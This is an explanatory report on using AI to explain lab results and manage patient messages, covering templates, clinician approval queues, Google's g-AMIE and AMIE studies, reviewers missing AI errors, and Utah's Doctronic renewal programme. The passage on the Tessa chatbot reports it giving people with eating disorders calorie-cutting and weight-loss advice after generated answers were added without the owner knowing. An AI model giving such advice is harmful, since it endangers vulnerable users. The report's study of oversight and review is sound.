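> Your potassium on 3 December was 5.3 mmol/L, slightly above the laboratory's range of 3.5 to 5.1. This often happens because of how the sample was taken or stored. Please have the test repeated within two weeks. If you notice muscle weakness or an irregular heartbeat, call 911.

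The software supplied only the date, the value and the range. The advice to repeat the test is tailored to the patient, but the clinic's doctors approved it in advance, as they would a standing order.

The condition about the previous value sends a second raised result to a clinician, so the system doesn't keep giving the patient the same advice. *Sustained hyperkalemia in an asymptomatic primary care patient* describes a woman whose potassium stayed between 5.3 and 5.9 in test after test. Kidney specialists put her on a low-potassium diet, which made no difference. Her doctors eventually decided that the most probable explanation was familial pseudohyperkalemia, an inherited trait in which red cells leak potassium after the blood has left the body, so the sample looks abnormal even though the patient's own level is normal. Without the condition, the system would have kept sending her requests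 for another sample.

No template applies to a potassium result of 6.4. A reply within one working day would also be too slow, so the system treats the result as a critical value and starts the emergency path. Laboratories use different thresholds, so the clinic has to set its own. According to *A New Perspective to Longstanding Challenges with Outpatient Hyperkalemia*, guidelines in Ontario had laboratories alert the clinician to a value between 6.2 and 6.6 only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and to a value above 6.6 at any hour. In Calgary, any value above 6.2 required a call day or night. A result of 6.4 at 10 p.m. would have reached a doctor that night in Calgary but not in Ontario. A clinic that relies on the laboratory to call about such results needs to know which practice its laboratory follows.

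The potassium result of 6.4 may still be false. *Spurious Hyperkalemia Without Hemolysis* reports the same value in a healthy 63-year-old man who had gone for a check-up. He had no kidney disease and took no medicine that affects potassium. A second sample the next day was 1.3 lower. His good health made an error likely, but nobody could be sure without the second sample. A template that told every patient who felt well that a 6.4 was probably a sampling error would have been right in his case, but it could be fatal for a patient whose potassium really was that high.

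### Selection errors and upkeep

Even a low error rate can produce many wrong messages. A health system might report 1,000 results a day, of which 700 match a template and 300 go to clinicians. If the software selected the wrong message for 1% of the 700, it would send seven wrong messages a day, or about 2,500 a year. Most might do little harm, but if one in seven falsely reassured a patient, that would happen about once a day.

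The clinic could loosen the conditions so that 800 results match, which would leave clinicians 100 fewer replies to write each day. But the stricter conditions excluded those extra 100 results, so they are probably harder. If 5% of them led to errors, wrong messages would rise from seven to twelve a day.

Template errors also tend to repeat, because a fault in a rule affects everyone who meets its conditions. Suleimenov and colleagues audited the Kazakh range table and found that the upper limit for glucose was 6.38 mmol/L for people aged 61 to 70 but 6.10 for older people. As a result, 28 patients with values between those limits fell into the reassuring category without a glucose flag. The lower limit was also faulty and produced 422 false flags for low glucose.

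A separate rule placed 697 patients in the category for markedly high glucose, although nearly four-fifths of them were below 7.0, the threshold for diabetes. The team corrected the table and rewrote the rule, which then moved only 147 patients. They could do this because the limits and rules were written down where someone could check them. Automated tests might not have caught the faulty limits, because software can pass them by correctly applying a wrong table.

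Even with the typing errors corrected, the Kazakh table's ranges describe the values common in a reference population, which are not always the values doctors want. After the corrections, 401 people with glucose at or above 5.6, the American threshold for prediabetes, still received the reassuring category with no glucose flag. A template could accurately describe their glucose as "within the laboratory's range" but not as "healthy". Clinicians have to choose which of the two a message means, and review that choice when guidelines, medicines or laboratory equipment change.

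### Three degrees of freedom for the model

A template system can work without a language model, but a model helps when patients ask questions in their own words, such as "Is the salt thing in my blood OK?" In the most restricted design, the model identifies what the patient is asking about and selects a template. It may confuse potassium with sodium, or choose the message for healthy adults when the patient has kidney disease. Ordinary code can then recheck the template's conditions, which should catch the second mistake. This check won't catch a correct message that fails to answer the question, such as one about repeating the test when the patient asked whether to stop eating bananas.

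In the second design, the model rewords an approved message, for instance in Spanish or for someone who reads at a ten-year-old's level. It may turn "often" into "usually", or drop the "if" that made an instruction conditional. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists lost nuance, poorly conveyed uncertainty and shifts in meaning among the risks of rewording.

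*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) has the best numbers on rewording. It pools 38 studies in which 508 lay people and clinicians assessed 12,922 AI-simplified imaging reports. On a five-point scale, lay readers rated the originals 2.16 for understandability and the simplified versions 4.04. The pooled error rate was 7.2% across 13 studies. In two studies with about 4,000 reports, 0.9% of the simplified reports had clinically significant errors. At that rate, about six of 700 reworded messages a day would have such an error, close to the seven wrong messages calculated earlier.

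The comparison is rough because imaging reports are long and technical. Rewording a short, plain template should produce fewer errors but also help less. Nearly all the studies used OpenAI models that are now old, and GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy than GPT-3.5. But clinicians were less confident about releasing the simplified reports to patients than about the reports' accuracy, and none of the 38 studies tested the method in everyday care. Readers rated their own understanding of a report, and those ratings may not match how well they understood it.

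Smaller studies show similar gains and problems. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* included a randomized comparison with 61 patients, who found the AI summaries clearer than the original reports and trusted them equally. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* compared 79 instructions to find which lowered the reading level most. Two radiologists judged the output from the chosen instruction accurate only 85% of the time. KFF Health News reported on a Colorado study of ChatGPT summaries of 30 imaging reports. Patients said in 108 of 118 responses that the summary made the report clearer, but the model sometimes overemphasized or underemphasized findings.

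A clinic can get most of the benefit of rewording without letting the model reword messages as it sends them. The model could draft each template at three reading levels in four languages, and clinicians and translators could approve all 12 versions. The system would then only have to select an approved version when it sends a message.

In the third design, the model writes freely but draws on approved sources, such as the clinic's leaflets and the patient's record. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* recommends a narrow task and a fixed set of permitted documents, with instructions to keep supplied numbers and point out missing information instead of inventing it. This should reduce fabrication, but the model can still apply a correct leaflet to the wrong patient, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. It can also leave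 out the most important result. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes a test in which a model explained the laboratory findings of a patient with cancer but did not mention a very high lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen.

Clinicians also noticed omissions at Stanford, where a tool built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted comments on test results for them to send. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 93 of the 244 clinicians who had used the tool. It found that 72% considered the tool useful for laboratory results, but 13 of the 16 written comments about accuracy were negative, and some clinicians complained that it skipped important tests.

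Patients are less able to notice such gaps. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026), 131 adults at UC San Diego asked an assistant about their own results in a test version of the portal. The assistant had instructions to rely only on the results provided. Patients gave it 81 out of 100 for usability, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. But the team reviewed only some early answers for accuracy and did not log the rest, so the study provides little evidence about whether the explanations were right.

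One participant, whose pathology report listed several bowel polyps, asked how worried to be. The researchers noted that one polyp was benign but large enough to need continued surveillance, and that patients may need help knowing what to ask. An approved template would mention the surveillance whether or not the patient asked.

The chatbot Tessa moved from fixed replies to free writing without its owner noticing. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered it to people worried about their eating or body image, and psychologists had written the fixed replies. In a randomized trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, those who used Tessa had fewer concerns about weight and shape after three and six months than women on a waiting list.

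In May 2023, as the association was closing its telephone helpline, an activist named Sharon Maxwell published some of Tessa's replies. The chatbot had recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within days. Cass, which ran the software, had added generated answers in an upgrade the year before, and the association said it had not known. The trial had tested only the scripted replies, so its good results did not show that the generated ones were safe. A clinic that buys a template system can require the vendor to get its approval before changing who or what writes the text.

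### Whether fixed wording helps patients

Many patients need basic help reading their test results before they need a personalized explanation. In one experiment in the review by He, 1,817 US adults looked at a standard table of results, and only 51% recognized that an HbA1c of 8.4% was outside the range. In another study, 24 people with experience of online results looked at a graph of potassium values. Eighteen found at least one feature confusing, and only two said they would seek urgent follow-up for an out-of-range value. Patients also ask for explanations that fit their own condition and reading level, according to He's review, and critics of templates object that a message written for thousands of people cannot answer one person's worry.

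Fixed explanations can help patients understand their test results. Older adults understood what their cholesterol and diabetes results meant better with added words or a video than with graphics. In a Dutch experiment, people who saw abnormal results without context became less ready to take part in their own care, but explanations and visuals prevented most of that decline. More detail is not always better. In an experiment with 6,766 adults, comprehension was highest when the display emphasized a single goal range.

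A clinic can also test fixed wording on patients before approving it. One patient in the studies did not know whether a "positive" result was good news, and others found "not optimal" alarming. The clinic can correct such a phrase once for all patients, whereas a model that writes each reply from scratch may use it again.

The largest study of standard explanations in ordinary care was less encouraging. In August 2024, Vanderbilt added a description of the test, a basic interpretation and a graphic to its most common test results. Steitz and colleagues found that patients messaged their clinical team within 24 hours for 17.5% of the results they viewed before the change and 17.3% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For tests ordered in primary care, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

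This is evidence against using such texts to reduce clinicians' workload, but it doesn't show whether patients understood more. People write to their doctors for many reasons, and someone who understands a result may have a better question to ask. Vanderbilt's texts were also more general than the potassium message above. They said the team would get in touch if a result needed action, but they weren't tailored to each patient's kidney tests, medicines and earlier values. Steitz and colleagues suggest testing more detailed or personalized material.

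Patients in several of the studies that He reviewed also wanted to know whether their doctor had seen the result. A clinic using a template can honestly tell a patient that its doctors approved the wording, but not that a doctor has looked at that patient's potassium result. A doctor's name at the bottom of the message could easily give the impression that one has.

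## Clinician sign-off before a reply reaches the patient

Many questions fit no template. A patient may ask about two results at once or mention a new symptom along with a number. The clinic could have a clinician answer such questions from scratch, or it could use an approval queue, in which the AI drafts the answer and a clinician reads it before the patient does. The queue gives the patient a tailored reply for which a licensed person is responsible, but its safety depends on how carefully the clinician reads the draft.

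### How an approval queue works

The 52-year-old man with an HbA1c of 6.8% asks through the portal, "Do I have diabetes?" The system tells him that a clinician will answer by the next working day. It then drafts a reply explaining that his result is in the range for diabetes and that he needs a second test to confirm it, and places the draft in the diabetes nurse's queue.

The nurse's screen shows the draft beside its evidence: the man's question in his own words, the new result, his earlier HbA1c values, his blood count and his medicine list. The nurse can approve, edit or reject the draft. If the blood count suggests iron deficiency, which can push HbA1c up, the nurse might reject the draft and ask a doctor. Somebody then has to write to or phone the man, because he is still expecting an answer.

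A clinician's approval should apply only to one text and the facts behind it. If a patient writes again an hour later to say he is losing weight and constantly thirsty, the software should withdraw the draft reply, even if a nurse has already approved it.

UC San Diego Health was early to adopt such a queue. According to AAMC's *How AI is helping doctors communicate with patients*, a chatbot in the patient portal drafted answers to non-urgent messages about appointments, repeat prescriptions and test results, and a clinician revised each draft. The message included a statement that software had generated it and a human had reviewed it.

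Some services send replies immediately and have a clinician review them by a deadline. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, which assigns each conversation to a general practitioner. The doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The patient gets a quick answer but may act on a wrong one before the doctor corrects it. A doctor must also be on duty whenever the chatbot is open.

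### Google's g-AMIE study

Vedadi and colleagues wanted to avoid the need for a doctor to be present. Their version of AMIE, g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), finishes the interview without giving individualized medical advice, so a primary care doctor can review the case later.

g-AMIE has three parts, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now old. One is a dialogue agent that takes a general history, lists possible diagnoses, asks further questions to tell them apart, and summarizes the conversation so the patient can correct it. Another is a guardrail that screens the agent's replies, which can be rewritten up to three times per turn. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

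After the interview, a third agent writes a note in the SOAP format, which most doctors know. Its four sections are subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (tests, treatment and follow-up). The agent writes them in that order so that it summarizes the facts before reasoning about them, then drafts a message to the patient.

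Google designed the review screen after interviewing 10 outpatient doctors. The transcript of the patient interview is on the left, the note is in the middle and the message is on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or calling the patient in for a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement in a randomized simulation modelled on medical students' practical examinations, with actors as patients. They used 60 scenarios, each with a known diagnosis, a list of appropriate next steps and ten red flags to ask about. Half involved conditions that, under UK guidance, a physician assistant should be able to handle alone, and the other half involved conditions beyond that level.

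Actors played each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who often treat patients under a doctor's supervision. The 20 doctors and 20 other clinicians in these control groups were also told to give no individualized advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message. Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Independent doctors then rated the results.

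| Share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Correct diagnosis came first on the list | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80% |
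| Raters judged the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants differed by a single consultation in how often they withheld advice. Raters found no case in which g-AMIE had definitely given advice. In a borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. But one of the doctors told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine to have a blood test because her dose needed adjusting, before a reviewer had agreed to it. These ratings are somewhat uncertain because only one person judged each consultation. When three people labelled 1,309 turns of older conversations, their agreement was 80%.

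g-AMIE's interviews were also more thorough, covering 64.2% of the red flags, against 40.0% and 51.7% in the two control groups. A good clinician would not ask about every red flag on such a list, so the third it missed is not necessarily dangerous. But a reviewer who reads only the note cannot tell whether the patient denied a symptom or was never asked about it, which is a good reason to keep the transcript on the screen.

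The 93.3% acceptance rate overstates how good g-AMIE's messages were. Reviewers could only send the message or order a follow-up consultation, and later said in interviews that they wanted other options, such as asking the patient a question directly. They also edited a great deal, and saw no clinically significant reason to change g-AMIE's message in only 55% of scenarios.

### When edits make a draft worse

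The reviewers' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios, did not change it in 43, and reduced it in 13 (21.7%). The same reviewers did better with drafts from humans, improving 12 of the doctors' diagnoses and 10 of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Vedadi and colleagues point out that this could be partly a statistical effect. A good draft has less room to improve than a poor one, so most changes can only make it worse. The finding also fits the NOHARM study, in which doctors with access to a strong model often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

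Reviewers check more than the diagnosis. Their edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to weaken the choice of tests, which was already strong, and to improve the follow-up advice. They often added a recommendation for more urgent care. They also corrected invented or misremembered details, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians'. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer who adds that symptom may prevent serious harm, even if the average rating of the diagnoses hardly changes.

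Some edits served other purposes, such as shortening a long note or making it suitable for billing. The independent raters may not have valued those changes. They judged that reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The reviewers' only training for the task was a set of general instructions. A clinic could reasonably hope that trained staff would do better, but Vedadi and colleagues did not test this.

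### The 40% time saving and the limits of simulation

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation. The time for a full consultation came from an earlier study, not from a group in this trial, which weakens the comparison. Typing to a patient is also slow, so the saving might be smaller or disappear when compared with a spoken visit. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer. The reviewers who were interviewed described the work as demanding.

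A simulation also cannot show what happens while a patient waits for the reviewer, because an actor following a script does not get sicker overnight, misread the message or fail to open it. The reviewers were told to act as though they were responsible for the outcome, but no patient could come to harm and no other patients were waiting. The scenarios had known answers and clear boundaries, whereas a real patient may have three problems and mention only one. The control groups were doing an unfamiliar job without training, so their results are a poor guide to how well they look after patients in ordinary practice. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which also paid for the study.

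### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), the first study of AMIE in a clinic, answers some of these questions. In the study, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston teaching hospital's primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. The Lancet published the study in October (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026).

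The rules were looser than g-AMIE's in that no clinician approved what AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses before they saw it. AMIE gave this information at the end of the chat, with disclaimers, for patients to discuss with their doctor. A physician did watch the whole conversation live through a shared screen, with orders to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

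The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, though by the usual statistical rule the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors added something for the patient three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians made corrections or additions in up to six chats.

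The doctors who later saw the patients had AMIE's transcript and summary. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended, and its first choice was right for 56%. Blinded raters found AMIE's management plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. Nobody showed those plans to patients or their doctors.

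These results are encouraging for history-taking but are weaker evidence of safety without a doctor watching, because the study had no comparison group and admitted only people whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. It also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and participants had to have a computer and speak English as their main language. Live supervision takes at least as much physician time as the chat, so it makes sense for a first trial but not for a service meant to save time.

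In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, the doctor had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. The study team had to store the files securely and email them, which caused delays. Some doctors also disliked receiving the material outside their usual preparation time, because they had to review the same patient twice. The patients saw a doctor anyway, but if a message had depended on that review, a queue that released it by default after a few hours would have sent it unread.

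Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger trial with the US healthcare provider Included Health that will compare conversational AI with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

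The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in April 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the method. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors known to the researchers. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it.

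On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one dealt with all four. At least 13 missed each error, so one unusually subtle mistake doesn't explain the average. Even so, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

According to epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in two thirds of the drafts, this suggests that they edited roughly a quarter but still left the error in. A clinic therefore cannot treat an edit as proof that someone checked the facts.

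The consequences depend on how many drafts are wrong to begin with. Suppose 5% are, or 50 in every 1,000. If reviewers catch two thirds of them, about 17 wrong replies reach patients. If reviewers miss two thirds, as in the experiment, about 33 do, and review still catches only about 17. At two minutes a draft, the clinic would then spend about 33 hours reviewing the 1,000 drafts, or nearly two hours for every error it caught.

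The catch rate in real practice could be higher or lower. The physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work, because they were not treating these patients and no one could be harmed. On the other hand, they had only 18 messages to review, and more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong. In a real queue, most drafts may be fine, and a reviewer who has approved 200 good ones in a row has less reason to check the next one closely.

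Psychologists call this kind of lapse automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of it. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

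When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Having a clinic's most senior staff review replies would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it, and their time costs the most. The AI was fictitious and was wrong far more often than a product should be, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

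Review can work much better than this. The review *For the record*, which covers software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many such errors are visible on the page because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. But to catch a wrong dose in a fluent reply, the reviewer has to open the patient's record. The review also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the reader has to recognize what is absent. That is a serious weakness for sign-off, because omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

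### What drafts cost in clinicians' time

Hospitals mostly adopted AI-drafted replies to save time, but so far the savings are small and uneven. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt less burdened, but results were inconsistent when their time was measured.

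*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%, so text quality was part of the problem. The system also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got a response, which gave staff more drafts to look at. A simple fix would be to decide whether a message needs an answer before drafting one.

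When clinicians did use a draft, the gain was modest. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports NYU research in which drafts shortened response times by about 20 seconds, though review and editing might cancel out that saving. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes another live study, covering 10,679 replies, in which drafts increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made the replies longer.

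Newer models have not obviously solved this. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 portal messages between more than 10,000 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers measured how closely AI drafts matched what physicians would write. The drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

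Leaving out a question the doctor would have asked is a more serious fault in a draft reply than wordiness. If a patient writes that a new tablet makes her dizzy, a doctor might first ask when it happens, and a polished draft that goes straight to advice can hide the fact that nobody asked. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) does not give its figures in minutes, and it notes that the team has yet to study how long doctors spend editing. A draft that differs from a doctor's usual style may also be good.

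All these pilots let clinicians ignore the draft and write their own reply. In an approval queue for a patient-facing system, someone has to deal with every draft because the patient is waiting for a reply. The low rates of use in the pilots suggest that such a queue could add to staff workload. If staff reject four drafts in five, they have to read every draft and still write most of the replies themselves.

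Reviewing AI drafts may save clinicians little time, even when the drafts are good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with chronic diseases, most of them urgent cases. The physicians rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. One case raised a minor concern, and none had a safety-critical problem. But the physicians reported that reviewing the drafts didn't save significant time compared with writing the reports themselves, which typically takes more than 15 minutes.

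Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. A doctor responsible for a report has to verify all of it, however accurate the software usually is, because nothing marks any errors. The study is very small, and its evidence on time is the physicians' own ratings, which varied between physicians.

The finding does not necessarily contradict the planted-error experiment, in which physicians let most errors through. The 24 reports contained no planted errors, so nobody knows how many the three physicians would have caught. People can also feel they have checked everything when they have mainly read it. The worst outcome for a clinic would be to pay for full verification and catch only a third of the errors.

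### Review by level of risk

Clinicians could make better use of the same review hours by dividing them according to risk. In *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*, Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) assume that emergency physicians cannot reasonably review everything an AI generates. They propose that nurses or quality coordinators check low-risk output, that physicians decide on high-risk recommendations and cases where the evidence conflicts, and that medical directors audit the system periodically. A reminder about visiting hours would therefore be reviewed separately from a suggestion about chest pain.

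They still want a clinician to sign off all discharge instructions before the patient sees them. When earlier language models wrote discharge materials, up to 18% of outputs had potentially harmful inaccuracies, and a patient who has just left hospital has no staff nearby to notice one.

Some invented figures show how tiers might help. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 drafts deal with medicines, new symptoms or abnormal results, and contain 30 of the 50 errors. The clinic could spend six minutes on each of these and one minute on each of the other 800, which takes the same 33 hours as before. If the longer review catches 70% of errors and the shorter one 20%, nine wrong replies get through in the first group and 16 in the second. The total falls from 33 wrong replies to 25, and far fewer of them concern the dangerous topics.

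The benefit depends on the software sorting messages correctly. If it files a message about dizziness under general wellbeing, the draft gets less attention than it would have had in a single queue. A clinic can limit this risk by letting the software raise a case's priority but not lower it. Zhang and colleagues' system has a rule of this kind. It labels each case urgent, needing attention or stable, and automatically makes a case urgent if the patient has missed essential monitoring, such as daily blood pressure checks for a patient with hypertension.

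As another safeguard, a doctor can fully review a random one in 50 of the low-risk drafts, so that the clinic eventually learns whether they really are low-risk. At 800 drafts a week, this adds a manageable 16 reviews, but an error that occurs in one draft in 500 could go unnoticed for months.

### Forced checks and limits on workload

A forced check makes the reviewer do something specific before the Send button works. In Zhang and colleagues' editor, a checkbox for confirming the medicines is next to the medicine list, and charts of the patient's readings are beside the sentences that describe them. The physicians found information easily in this layout. But after a few hundred cases, reviewers may tick the box out of habit.

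Asking reviewers a question would make it harder for them to approve a draft without thinking. The software could hide the draft until the reviewer has chosen what the reply should recommend, such as a repeat test, a phone call or no action, and then flag any disagreement between that choice and the draft. This addresses automation bias directly, because reviewers cannot rely on a suggestion they have not seen. It also uses up much of the time the draft was supposed to save, so a clinic would probably reserve it for high-risk cases.

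Some checks concern who will read the reply rather than its medical content. A parent may write from a teenager's account, and a reply that mentions contraception could reveal something the teenager told the doctor in confidence. The systematic review of draft replies describes a simulated test in which GPT-4 recognized that a parent or other proxy was writing in 76% of such messages. It disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. A line on the review screen showing who will read the reply is easy to add.

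A nurse who needs six minutes to review a high-risk draft can handle ten an hour with no breaks. If 20 arrive in an hour, either patients wait or each draft gets three minutes, and a busy clinic can easily start rushing reviews without anyone deciding to. A cap on drafts per reviewer makes the shortage of review time visible. Neither Rehman and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested such a cap, and the right number would vary with the cases.

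A cap also requires a plan for the drafts that exceed it. Rehman and colleagues suggest asking vendors which staff receive which outputs, how quickly they must respond, and what happens when nobody responds in time. The system could pass the draft to a second reviewer, give the patient a later time for the reply, or offer an appointment. It should not send an unapproved draft when the deadline passes, because drafts that make a reviewer hesitate are the most likely to be late.

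## Human approval of changes to care plans and medicines

An approval queue controls what a patient reads. Changes to her care plan need a separate control, because a mistake in the plan keeps doing harm until someone notices it.

### What counts as a change

Care-plan changes include starting or stopping a medicine, altering its dose or timing, ordering or cancelling a test, changing a treatment goal, and rescheduling a follow-up visit.

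Some care-plan changes that look clerical can affect treatment. Software that removes duplicate orders might cancel a second potassium test that the doctor ordered to check the first result. If it moves a blood pressure visit from March to June, the patient may spend three more months on the wrong dose. Raising an HbA1c goal from 7% to 8% doesn't change any prescription, but a reading of 7.6% will no longer prompt anyone to act.

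Renewals are harder to classify because they keep the drug and dose the same, but without one the patient would stop taking the medicine, so someone has to decide that she should continue. For the woman with a potassium of 5.8, either renewing lisinopril for 90 days or refusing to renew it could be the wrong decision. Much of the dispute over Utah's programme is about whether a renewal is paperwork or a clinical decision.

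### Approval, protocol or audit

Clinics can keep control of changes in three ways. The strictest is to have a clinician approve each change the AI proposes before it takes effect. A good proposal shows the current dose, the new dose, the reason for the change and the date of every test it relies on. It also lets the clinician approve each change separately. A doctor might want to repeat the woman's potassium test but not pause her lisinopril, and a single Approve button for both would make it easy to accept the pause along with the test. Who should approve depends on the change. A nurse may be able to repeat a blood test under a standing order but usually cannot change a dose. Patients have to wait for approval and reviewers miss errors, as with the queue for drafted replies.

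Under an approved protocol, clinicians approve a set of rules and the AI makes changes by itself within them. This suits insulin well because the arithmetic is easy and few patients have a clinician who can do it every few days. Many people with type 2 diabetes start long-acting insulin at a low dose and raise it in small steps until their morning glucose is in range. A protocol might have the AI add 2 units every three days while the morning reading stays above 130 mg/dL, cut the dose by 10% after any reading below 70, stop increases at a maximum dose, and alert the clinic to any reading below 54.

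Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested this arrangement in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 32 adults to eight weeks of either usual care or a voice assistant that asked for their readings and adjusted their insulin by a protocol. The median time to reach the best dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days with usual care, where most patients had not reached it when the trial ended. Thirteen of the 16 patients with the assistant brought their glucose under control, compared with four of the 16 without it.

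These differences are large, but they mainly show the value of adjusting insulin often. Sixteen patients are also too few to reveal uncommon harm. If the assistant caused a dangerous drop in glucose in one patient in ten, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of seeing no cases among 16 patients. A protocol is safe only for the patients its writers planned for. Someone who starts steroid tablets or stops eating because of a stomach bug needs different rules, so the software has to ask about such changes before every step.

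In the loosest arrangement, the AI acts alone and clinicians audit all or a sample of its decisions afterwards. Patients don't have to wait for approval, but if the AI wrongly renews a daily tablet for 90 days and a doctor reviews the case a month later, the patient has already taken about 30 tablets. Audits are better for finding recurring faults than for protecting the first patient affected.

A programme can move from one arrangement to another as evidence builds up. Utah planned to do so with Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors.

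### What Utah's contract with Doctronic allows

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. Its contract with Doctronic, which the parties signed in October 2025, is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorizes a prescription renewal under the contract. The contract lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The service went live in January 2026.

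The AI may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a medicine or modify a treatment plan. The contract lists 192 permitted medicines, including vitamin E, melatonin, lisinopril and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The list excludes controlled substances, which carry a risk of abuse. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician in person or by video.

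A request goes through these steps:

1. Doctronic tells the patient that she is dealing with an AI and how it will use her data. An outside identity service then checks who she is.
2. She sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug, dose and name, and matches the name to her identity.
3. The AI looks her up in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data between prescribers and pharmacies. If it finds a more recent prescription, for instance with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
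4. It asks about the medicine, the reason for taking it, how well it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illness and monitoring tests, allergies, and symptoms.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

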